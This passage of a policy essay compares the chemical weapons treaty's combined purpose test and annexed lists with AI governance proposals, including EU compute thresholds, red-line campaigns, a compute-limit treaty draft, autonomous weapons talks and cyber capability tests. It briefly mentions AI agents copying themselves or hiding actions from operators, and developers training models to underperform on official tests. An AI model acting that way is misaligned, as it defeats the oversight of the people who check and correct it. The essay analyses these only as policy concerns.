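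A company whose model crosses that line must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The provider of a designated model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

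This rule is the closest thing in AI law to the chemical treaty's combined definition, which uses a purpose test to set the scope of the ban and lists to direct inspections.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Systemic-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Purpose, checked against types and quantities | Capability, compared with the most advanced models |
| Consequence of meeting it | The chemical is a banned weapon | The model is legal, but its provider has extra duties |
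| Specific part | 47 entries for chemicals and families of chemicals | A computing threshold, plus the criteria in Annex XIII |
| Effect of the specific part | Declarations, inspections and some caps | Notification, and a presumption the company can contest |
| Anything it leaves out | Still banned if meant as a weapon, but inspectors seldom look | Still covered if capable enough, but somebody has to find out |
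| Who can change it | The member states, with a vote if any of them objects | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object |

The two are most alike in that their general tests still cover what the specific part leaves out, and both tests depend on an authority to look for such cases. They differ most in what the general test measures. The systemic-risk rule ignores purpose, so a company that trains a model for medical research has the same duties as one that trains it for hacking. That is reasonable for testing and security duties, since thieves could misuse either model, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

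The capability test also moves as the best models improve. A model that matched the best in 2025 may fall well behind by 2027, but it will still be just as useful to an attacker, as sarin remained just as deadly after chemists invented stronger nerve agents. A moving test makes sense if the main worry is that the newest models will do things nobody has seen, but less sense for a known danger, such as help with making a nerve agent.

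The computing threshold creates the opposite problem because it does not change automatically. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They describe both models as near-frontier, yet both fall below the European threshold. They add that models trained with the same amount of computing power get better quickly because algorithms and data improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 10²⁴ in 2026, and a developer could reach it without notifying anyone.

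The Act's drafters expected this, so Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. In the meantime, the Commission's power to designate smaller models partly makes up for an outdated threshold. The rules still leave a gap for companies that adapt someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. It could give the model a good deal of training in hacking before reaching that limit.

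### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments for a political agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched it in September, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW.

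The campaign's red lines would apply "under any circumstances", as the bans in the two weapons conventions do. The campaign lists examples of AI uses and AI behaviours that it would prohibit. The uses are handing decisions on nuclear launches to AI, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, posing as a human, sexual abuse and manipulation of children, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts. The behaviours concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down.

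Some of these entries are narrow enough to check. For example, a government either gives an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons or it does not. China and the United States have already agreed that humans should keep that decision. But the entry on nuclear launch would not clearly cover a system that only advises a general, even if the general has a few minutes to decide and always follows the advice.

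Other entries sound specific but depend on a broad judgement. The campaign would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". A model that explains ordinary chemistry well could do that to some degree, and the entry sets no minimum level of help and makes no exception for people working on antidotes. The entry also prohibits systems that violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Conventions, which would bring in the treaties' purpose tests. But those tests apply to what people do, so someone would still have to decide whose purpose puts a system in violation.

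The self-replication entry covers systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". It therefore covers an agent that spreads on its own, but not one that a criminal has authorised to spread. The shutdown entry, by contrast, is too broad. Read strictly, it could cover any sufficiently capable model that people can download, because the developer cannot switch off the downloaded copies.

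The campaign replies to such objections that its red lines are only examples. It endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It also defends starting with a short list because red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". This is a good political argument, since governments that disagree about the purposes of surveillance may still agree about nuclear launches. The campaign wants a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification and an independent oversight body. But it proposes no general clause for dangers missing from the list, and it does not specify who could add to the list later.

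### The experts in London

The Future Society continued the discussion at a closed meeting in London on 4 December 2025, with 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society across 16 countries. They discussed seven areas: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The specific red lines in the resulting report have notable support but "do not represent full consensus".

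Several of these red lines prohibit a technique. To keep a model's abilities from growing faster than people can follow, one would ban "online learning", in which the model keeps updating itself while in use. An inspector could check for online learning. But the ban would also cover a harmless spam filter that learns from each day's messages, and it would not stop a company from using its current model to design and train the next one, which requires no online learning. Participants noted that this kind of self-improvement had already begun and that any limit on it would look arbitrary.

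Other proposals rely on effects. The experts discussed barring a system from release if it could change people's beliefs, or make them emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of many users. They disagreed about what should count as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system had caused psychological harm. The dispute also matters for existing law, because Article 5 of the AI Act covers only manipulation that "materially" distorts behaviour. Several participants feared that companies would keep asking for numbers until it was too late to act.

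One suggested remedy was the uplift study, an experiment that compares the results of people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. If canvassers change the minds of 5 voters in 100 alone and 9 in 100 with a model, the model's uplift is 4 voters in 100. That figure gives regulators something concrete to discuss, but someone still has to decide whether the limit should be 2 or 10.

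The report proposes using records of AI incidents to keep the red lines up to date, since they would show where a line is missing or badly drawn. Europe came to amend Article 5 in this way. The method works for visible, limited harms but would be of little use against a disaster that happens once. The report also proposes that regulators hold companies to the limits in their own safety policies. This would be quick because the policies already exist, but they would make weak red lines because companies can rewrite them.

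Participants also expected governments to look for exemptions. States and companies might cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight is enough because their country must win the AI race.

### A draft treaty based on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute published the full text of a proposed treaty to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

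Inspectors cannot look for superintelligence in a laboratory because it does not exist yet, so the proposed treaty would control what is needed to make it. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the AI Act, and the training runs for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceeded that limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

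These limits depend on the size of the training run, whatever the model is for. A hospital that trained a large enough model to read scans would exceed them too, unless the parties made an exception. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

A further rule makes the limits easier to check by barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, together they would pass the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A small unmonitored group could therefore easily break the approval rule but would struggle to reach the prohibited scale. Fifty such groups that linked their chips over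 the internet could in principle reach that scale in two weeks, though slow connections would make it take longer.

Better algorithms could make a dangerous model possible below the limits, so the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification of the treaty. This restriction is the closest the treaty comes to a general test, and it would cover methods nobody has invented yet. But officials would have to judge where a line of research is heading, and much computer science could help with superintelligence in some way. The proposal covers research, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden work.

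The parties could change the computing limits after the treaty took effect. An executive council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. The treaty's designers want few parties to have to approve changes, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. They argue that the initial membership reflects where the power lies and that the council could admit others. Changes would be faster than at the OPCW, where one objection sends a change to the whole membership, but all other countries would be expected to accept limits set by the United States and China, which are rivals.

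The proposal acknowledges that countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the controls. It argues that an unrestrained race would be worse. It also concedes that new methods of developing AI could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it does not exist.

### The text on autonomous weapons

States themselves have gone furthest on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. Government experts have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that has separate protocols for particular weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the parties asked the experts for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The result could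 therefore become a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without a human operator's intervention. The Dutch chair put the meaning on record before the adoption, in a United Nations transcript. The description depends on what a system can do. The experts had considered, but not adopted, proposals based on the purpose a system was designed for or on its main function.

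The choice stops manufacturers from avoiding the definition by calling a weapon defensive, since almost any weapon could be described that way. It also resembles the chemical treaty's test for toxicity, which depends on what a chemical can do. But that treaty presumes toxic chemicals to be weapons, whereas an autonomous weapon that fits the definition is lawful unless it breaks a further rule.

Those rules mostly apply the existing law of war. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited systems that nobody could use in compliance with that law, and any use whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It named no weapons, but it let states keep prohibited systems solely for training and developing countermeasures, in the "minimum quantity necessary". This small purpose test is another form of the types-and-quantities test, and it should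 work fairly well because an inspector can count drones in a training school.

The chair also explained that the category covers a system if officers give it a class of targets, such as any tank it finds in a valley, and let it choose which to attack, but not if they send it after a particular formation of tanks they have picked out. A commander who wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to describe a broad class of targets as one formation.

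EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, finds the description too loose in another way. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final wording, "operating together", could include a distant sensor that happens to supply data for one attack and not for the next. Because the description depends on what a system can do, states might have to give such sensors the legal review that they owe new weapons. The chair had told the experts on 31 August that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers normally design integration in advance, while a network can form different combinations from hour to hour.

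In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a weapon may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also wanted to restore a clause limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects, such as a bus carrying troops, may return to civilian use within hours.

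Its proposed ban would cover systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Such a test depends on how the weapon works, so an investigator could apply it to a captured drone without knowing its owner's plans.

Turkey's delegate said that the word "must" in the report only restated duties that each state already had, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. On that reading, the text would prohibit nothing that the law of war does not already prohibit.

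The table compares the six texts.

| Text | What it names | General test | Who can change it | What could slip past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Banned practices | None | The Parliament and member states, by a new law | Practices nobody has listed |
| AI Act, systemic risk | A computing threshold | Capability close to the best models | The Commission, subject to objections | Efficient models and small modifications |
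| Global Call | Examples of uses and behaviours | None | Unspecified | AI that only advises on a launch, or copying that a criminal authorises |
| The Future Society | Techniques, abilities and effects | None | Unspecified; incident records would prompt changes | Self-improvement without online learning |
| Scher and colleagues | Computing and chip limits | Research towards superintelligence | At first, the United States and China | Better algorithms and linked small clusters |
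| Autonomous weapons report | No weapons | Capability, then the law of war | The parties, by consensus | Weapons that target people, if their effects are predictable |

### Geneva, November 2026

Automated Decision Research reported that more than 70 states had backed the experts' work as a basis for negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the September text did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed launching negotiations. The decision required consensus at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November.

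Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

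States now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the instrument's rules could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. Løvold concluded that states serious about limiting these weapons would have to do so elsewhere. They could agree on stricter rules in a forum without a veto, but Russia and the United States could then stay out.

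## The argument for combining a purpose test with annexed lists

Most of the AI texts name forbidden practices or set a computing limit, and few have a general test for what they leave out. The chemical treaty's definition combines lists with a general test. The argument for copying it starts with an older question in legal theory about how much lawmakers should settle in advance.

### Rules and standards

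Lawyers call a law a rule if its drafters fix its content before people act, and a standard if they leave a judge to work it out afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write than standards, but that standards cost more to apply, because everybody who wants to obey one has to work out what it requires, and a court later has to do the same.

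Kaplow's example in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) is close to the subject of the weapons treaties. A government can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of hazardous substances and let courts decide which ones those are. To draw up the list, the government must first pay for studies. Under the general ban, each factory has to study the matter itself or guess. Kaplow concludes that rules, like the list, make more sense when many people do the same thing, and standards, like the general ban, when each situation is rare. Thousands of dry cleaners throw away the same fluids, so it makes sense to tell them all in advance how to dispose of them. It may not be worth writing a rule for a substance that hardly anybody uses.

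The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose the tests and meetings needed to write one list entry cost $3 million, and the entry cuts from $100,000 to $10,000 what each developer spends on lawyers and experts to find out whether a planned model is lawful. The entry saves $90,000 per developer, so it pays for itself once 34 developers need the answer. An entry on a danger that concerns only five developers would not be worth its cost unless it also prevented some harm.

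Kaplow treats the difference between a general ban and a rule as a matter of degree. A general ban becomes more like a rule when lawmakers add a partial list or some criteria, or when a court's decision settles a question for later cases. But he sees little merit in waiting for a case when the open question is already known, because people go without guidance in the meantime and a study would usually teach more than a single lawsuit would. The OPCW's members took 19 years after the Moscow theatre siege to decide that police may not use airborne anaesthetics.

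The theory fits weapons badly in one respect. A court can decide what a standard requires after a factory has polluted a river, but the meaning of a ban on germ weapons should be clear before an epidemic. The weapons treaties avoid some of this difficulty because they also forbid developing and holding a weapon, so a violation can be identified before anyone uses one. Licensing can also avoid it because, as Kaplow notes, when an official has to approve an activity before it begins, the decision comes first under either a rule or a standard.

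Applied to AI, the argument for a combined definition has five premises:

1. The capabilities that make AI dangerous also make it useful, so a ban has to depend on purpose.
2. Nobody can list future dangers in advance, so the ban has to be general.
3. Inspectors need named items to look for.
4. Facts that an inspector can observe are good evidence of purpose.
5. States can change the lists fast enough.

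### Capabilities with honest uses

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers good evidence that dangerous and useful capabilities come together. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone would be able to download. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company also said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, at a time of growing fear about AI-powered attacks.

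*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot did not deliberately train the model to hack. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training, and Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the training exercises. A ban on models that can break into software would therefore be close to a ban on good programming models. Defenders also want this ability, and Moonshot argues that open models help people check old code that seldom gets a security review.

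Gupta and Reddie (2026), two researchers at Berkeley, would nevertheless include capability in the definition. *The LLM Mirage* defines AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help with either. A system that can design new pathogens or discover unknown software flaws would meet this definition whatever its developer intended. They argue that intent is hard to prove and that a rule based on intent alone does too little to prevent harm.

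That is a sensible basis for deciding which models to test or license for export, which is largely what they want it for. It would be too broad as the definition of a banned weapon, because it would cover the model a bank uses to find security flaws in its own systems. Gupta and Reddie would exempt a large model used for benign purposes if there are no credible scenarios for misusing it. But there are always credible scenarios for misusing a model that millions of people can use, so regulators would still have to ask what each user is doing with it.

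A few AI behaviours, unlike capabilities, have almost no lawful use. It is hard to think of an honest reason for an AI agent to copy itself to outside computers without permission, or to hide its actions from its operator, except in an experiment on such behaviour. Banning these behaviours outright also has a practical advantage, because Lamberth and Scharre found in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 study of past agreements, that states at war have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early limits on bombing and submarines, which allowed some attacks and forbade others, collapsed.

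Lamberth and Scharre count the chemical and biological treaties among the complete bans, although both rest on a purpose test. The treaties ban every gas attack, so a soldier never has to decide whether a particular one is allowed. The difficult judgements about purpose come up in factories and laboratories. An AI treaty could give users an equally simple rule, such as a ban on any use of AI to spread disease, and leave the difficult judgements to officials who examine developers.

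So the premise holds for capabilities, but drafters can still ban a few behaviours outright, much as the chemical weapons treaty bans shells designed to spread nerve gas.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Specific bans can be too narrow. Before the First World War, states agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. In the war's first poison gas attack, at Ypres, the Germans released chlorine from containers on the ground, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. Specific bans can also be too broad. The 1899 Hague Convention outlawed expanding bullets in war, and police now use them because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

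States did better with blinding lasers. The protocol that bans them covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on power, so more powerful lasers do not make it obsolete. The ban has held so far, but it was an easy case because blinding lasers never became an important weapon.

General wording makes it hard for people to know what a rule forbids. Kaplow notes that when people can find out cheaply what the law requires, fewer of them give up harmless activities out of fear, and fewer do harmful things by mistake. Suppose a treaty forbids AI work "intended to cause mass harm". A university laboratory wants to train a model on how viruses escape the immune system, to design vaccines. It cannot know how an official will judge the project. A large company would pay for legal advice, but the laboratory might drop the idea.

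Gupta and Reddie's own definition has this weakness. They intend the phrase about asymmetric advantage to narrow the scope, but they apply it to AI for military logistics, so it could cover software that plans routes for supply lorries. They exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need "substantial retraining" before it could identify military targets. A company selling such a model would want to know how much retraining counts as substantial.

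Drafters have several ways to reduce the uncertainty. They can require that the accused knew what the work was for, as the Harvard Sussex draft does. They can set a minimum level of harm, which would have excluded the American poisoned doorknob case. They can also list the permitted purposes, as the chemical treaty does. An office could answer developers' questions before they start work, then publish the answers with trade secrets removed. In Kaplow's terms, each answer would turn part of the standard into a rule.

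Some uncertainty is useful, because detailed rules can help cheats see exactly where the line is and plan around it. Kaplow gives tax evasion as an example. A company that wanted to sell an attack tool just outside a list would have more to fear from a general clause than from the list. The same clause worries the vaccine laboratory, so the office that answers questions is important. With such an office, the premise holds and the uncertainty is tolerable.

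### Something for inspectors to look for

The chemical treaty's history supports the claim that inspectors need named items. The OPCW checks listed chemicals and certain plants, and most governments have done little about the rest. Listed AI capabilities would be harder to verify than sarin in a drum, because a model has a capability only to some degree.

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network where a full attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. An annexed list would have to specify the maximum number of steps a model may complete.

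The results also depend on which tasks the testers choose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two successive OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. (Irregular is a company that tests AI models for such abilities.)

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
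| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A list of models that solve half of the easy challenges would include GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. The same threshold on the hard challenges would exclude both. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

The number of attempts also matters, and an entry that omits it is nearly meaningless. Moonshot counted a task as solved if its model succeeded within three tries, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%. If all the tasks were equally hard and each try were independent, the model would solve roughly 42% on a single try and over 99% within ten. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true spread is smaller.

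Testers can deal with much of this by describing the test precisely. Gupta and Reddie want each test to specify its data, scoring method, conditions and hardware. An entry would also need to fix the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. Gupta and Reddie add that testing knowledge is not enough, since a model may answer questions about the ingredients of a nerve agent without being able to plan how to make one.

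The line would still be somewhat arbitrary, but so are the chemical treaty's figures of 30 and 200 tonnes. A slightly misplaced line does limited damage as long as crossing it leads only to a declaration and an inspection. A model just below the line would escape routine checks, but anyone who used it for an attack would still break the general ban.

Cheating is a more serious worry. Gupta and Reddie warn that people game a measure once it becomes a target, and a developer might train a model to do badly on the official test. Independent testers with unpublished tasks would make that harder. Lamberth and Scharre also warn that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. Loading a different model takes minutes, far less than the time and equipment needed to convert a chemical plant. They suggest, among other measures, devices that monitor software continuously and chips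 with the approved program built in. They admit that continuous monitoring needs further technical progress, and that an innocent update just before a war might look like a breach.

Some proposals list computing power instead of relying on tests of models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer this approach because officials can measure computing power before a model exists, while tests may miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Gupta and Reddie object that a computing-power list misses small specialised systems. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips, with real military effect.

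A list that only directs inspections can include both training-run size and test results. A large training run is a reason to inspect a developer, as the OPCW inspects plants with versatile equipment, and a test result is a reason to inspect more closely. The premise for combining a purpose test with such a list holds, although the items on an AI list will be less clearly defined than molecules and easier for developers to disguise.

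### Evidence of purpose when copies are free

The types-and-quantities test is the treaties' main check on false claims of peaceful purpose. For example, a tonne of toxin in an antidote laboratory is evidence that the laboratory's claimed purpose is false. A thousand copies of an AI model would be almost no evidence of purpose, because copying a model is nearly free and a busy company may run that many at once for ordinary customers. An AI treaty therefore needs substitutes for this test.

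Training data is the nearest equivalent to the type of a chemical. Before releasing its model, Moonshot removed security-related material at two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. Each model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The tasks used recently disclosed flaws, with the usual defences switched on. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

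The share of failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still very good at hacking. Maier, whose account follows Moonshot's announcement, calls the effect measurable but limited. He also notes that outsiders could not check the comparison, which used the company's own private test. Discarding the material works better as evidence of purpose than as a safety measure, because a company building a hacking tool would be unlikely to discard material that improves the tool.

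Keeping such material, however, proves little, because any large collection of code contains some. Training data becomes incriminating when it is narrow. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A general-purpose model doesn't need such data. An annexed list could name data of this kind and require developers to report the same comparison that Moonshot made, as Maier suggests others might be asked to do.

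Safeguards give some indication of what a deployer is willing to allow. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If about one trick in twelve works, someone who tries ten unrelated ones has nearly a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, though the repeated attempts would be evidence about that person. Safeguards mean much less in a downloadable model because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, people can retrain it for a new use without repeating the costly original training.

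Access rules can respond to such evidence. OpenAI monitors accounts it judges to be higher risk more closely and makes the model refuse a broader range of their requests, including more dual-use ones. An inspector could read these rules, check whether the company follows them and see how it treated a suspicious customer. None of this is possible once someone outside the company runs the model on their own computer.

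Computing power seems the natural substitute for quantity, though it works mainly for training. A very large training run shows that a developer wants a capable model, but not what the developer wants it for. Using a finished model takes far less computing power. Thousands of attacks would be hard to hide, but a firm whose programmers use AI all day could probably hide a single attack in its normal usage, as the waterworks could hide one missing drum of chlorine.

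This is the weakest of the premises, and it is only partly true. When a company runs the model itself, an inspector can learn a good deal from its data, safeguards, customer rules and logs together, perhaps more than from a warehouse of chemicals. Once the weights are public, the developer's choices before release are the only evidence anyone can routinely inspect, and a user's purpose shows only in what the user does. Most checks on openly published models would therefore have to happen before publication.

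### Twenty-seven months and eight months

The new Schedule 1 entries, including those for Novichoks, took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. Seven months passed before any state proposed a change, the dispute and the vote took another 13, and the last seven were mostly the waiting period before the change took effect.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve it every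 time.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer gets.

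Novichoks had existed for decades before the OPCW listed them, so the danger did not change during the delay. In AI, the danger changed within eight months. At the OPCW's pace, diplomats could have voted on an entry about small, weakly defended networks after models had learned to break into much stronger ones.

Computing thresholds become too high over time, as developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, which means it fell to an eighth over 27 months. If language models improved at the same rate, a threshold that took 27 months to revise would end up eight times too high. An entry based on a test result becomes too broad instead, because more ordinary models pass the test as they improve. Eventually the list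 covers nearly everything and no longer helps inspectors decide where to look. AI lists would need regular deletions, which the chemical schedules have hardly needed.

There are faster ways to update these limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the computing limit, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. Gupta and Reddie want a permanent testing programme whose results would trigger an immediate update of American export thresholds. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

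States may be reluctant to let experts bind them in this way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinates its export controls by consensus, and notes accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the arrangement's lists. Governments would find it easier to give up a veto if a new entry led only to declarations and inspections, which is another reason to keep the ban itself out of the list.

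Rules that can be changed quickly are also risky without a general test. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that limited exports of AI chips and models, mainly according to computing power. Within four months a new administration announced that it would withdraw the framework, and in December it authorised sales of powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the reversal was easy because nobody had defined the harm that the thresholds were meant to prevent, so the debate turned to industrial advantage. The change of government also explains some of the reversal, but an agreed purpose test would give experts a standard for judging thresholds and give critics a way to show that a change had nothing to do with security.

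Frequent changes would also hurt developers who had already spent money. Kaplow, writing about legal changes in general, generally opposes exempting or compensating investors who lose money. If investors know they will get their money back when the government bans a dangerous product, they will put too much into products that may turn out to be dangerous. On this reasoning, a new entry should apply to existing models. But a new entry cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. A list that took 27 months to change would have been too late for either.

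The premise is therefore false if the lists change as slowly as the chemical treaty's do. It could become true if states let a technical body change the lists within weeks and kept the consequences of a listing modest. Before each update, the purpose test would still make an attack unlawful, as it did in Salisbury, but inspectors would have no particular reason to look for the model involved.

### The case that no such treaty is coming

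Even a well-designed treaty is useless if the important states will not join it. James Lewis (2026) thinks that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. His article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, responds to proposals that followed the first AI-designed viruses, which researchers had made to kill bacteria.

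Lewis argues that successful agreements begin with a shared fear. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had been through the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no such shared fear about AI. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. Adding more countries makes agreement harder, yet Europe, Russia and perhaps India would all want to take part alongside the United States and China. Governments may also negotiate in bad faith. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

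He also doubts that controls on dual-use technology can be reasonable. People working against germ weapons in the past even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs. Finally, he thinks biological weapons are easy to make and hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He overstates this when he says that nobody has used one outside a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

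Lamberth and Scharre answered some of this three years earlier. They argue that agreements can reduce suffering even when some parties violate them, and cite the chemical treaty as one that has been effective, with exceptions. States have also agreed to restrictions before any disaster, on blinding lasers, nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases in Antarctica. Arms control also takes patience. The leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss it, with modest results.

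Their account also supports Lewis on an important point. They find that states give up weapons that are not especially valuable to them, which is why most have renounced poison gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. Hacking is valuable to every large intelligence service, so a broad ban on AI for cyberattacks has poor prospects. A ban on AI help with nerve agents and plague has better prospects, because nearly all governments have already promised never to have such weapons.

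Partial success is more useful for some AI controls than for others. Controls on computing power can still help if a few chips get past them, because a developer needs a great many to train a leading model. The same is not true of controls on the model itself, because once one copy is published, everyone can use it.

Lewis's warning about thresholds also applies to lists. A computing limit can favour whichever country trains more efficiently, and the near-frontier Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already falls below the European limit. A purpose test gives neither side that advantage, because it forbids the same conduct whatever equipment a country has. It would also leave breweries alone unless somebody intended to grow anthrax in them. But each government would have to trust the other's account of its purposes, and Wasil and colleagues conclude from the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties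 that verification is essential to any agreement on AI. If Washington and Beijing refuse inspections, a purpose test would restrain them about as little as the biological treaty restrained the Soviet Union, which produced anthrax at Sverdlovsk after ratifying it.

Lewis sees some role for treaties, and suggests asking what governments need to add to existing ones, beginning with the Biological Weapons Convention. For AI and biological weapons, this would take a much smaller negotiation than a new treaty, because the convention's members settled in 1972 which purposes to forbid.

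## A combined AI prohibition tested on hard cases

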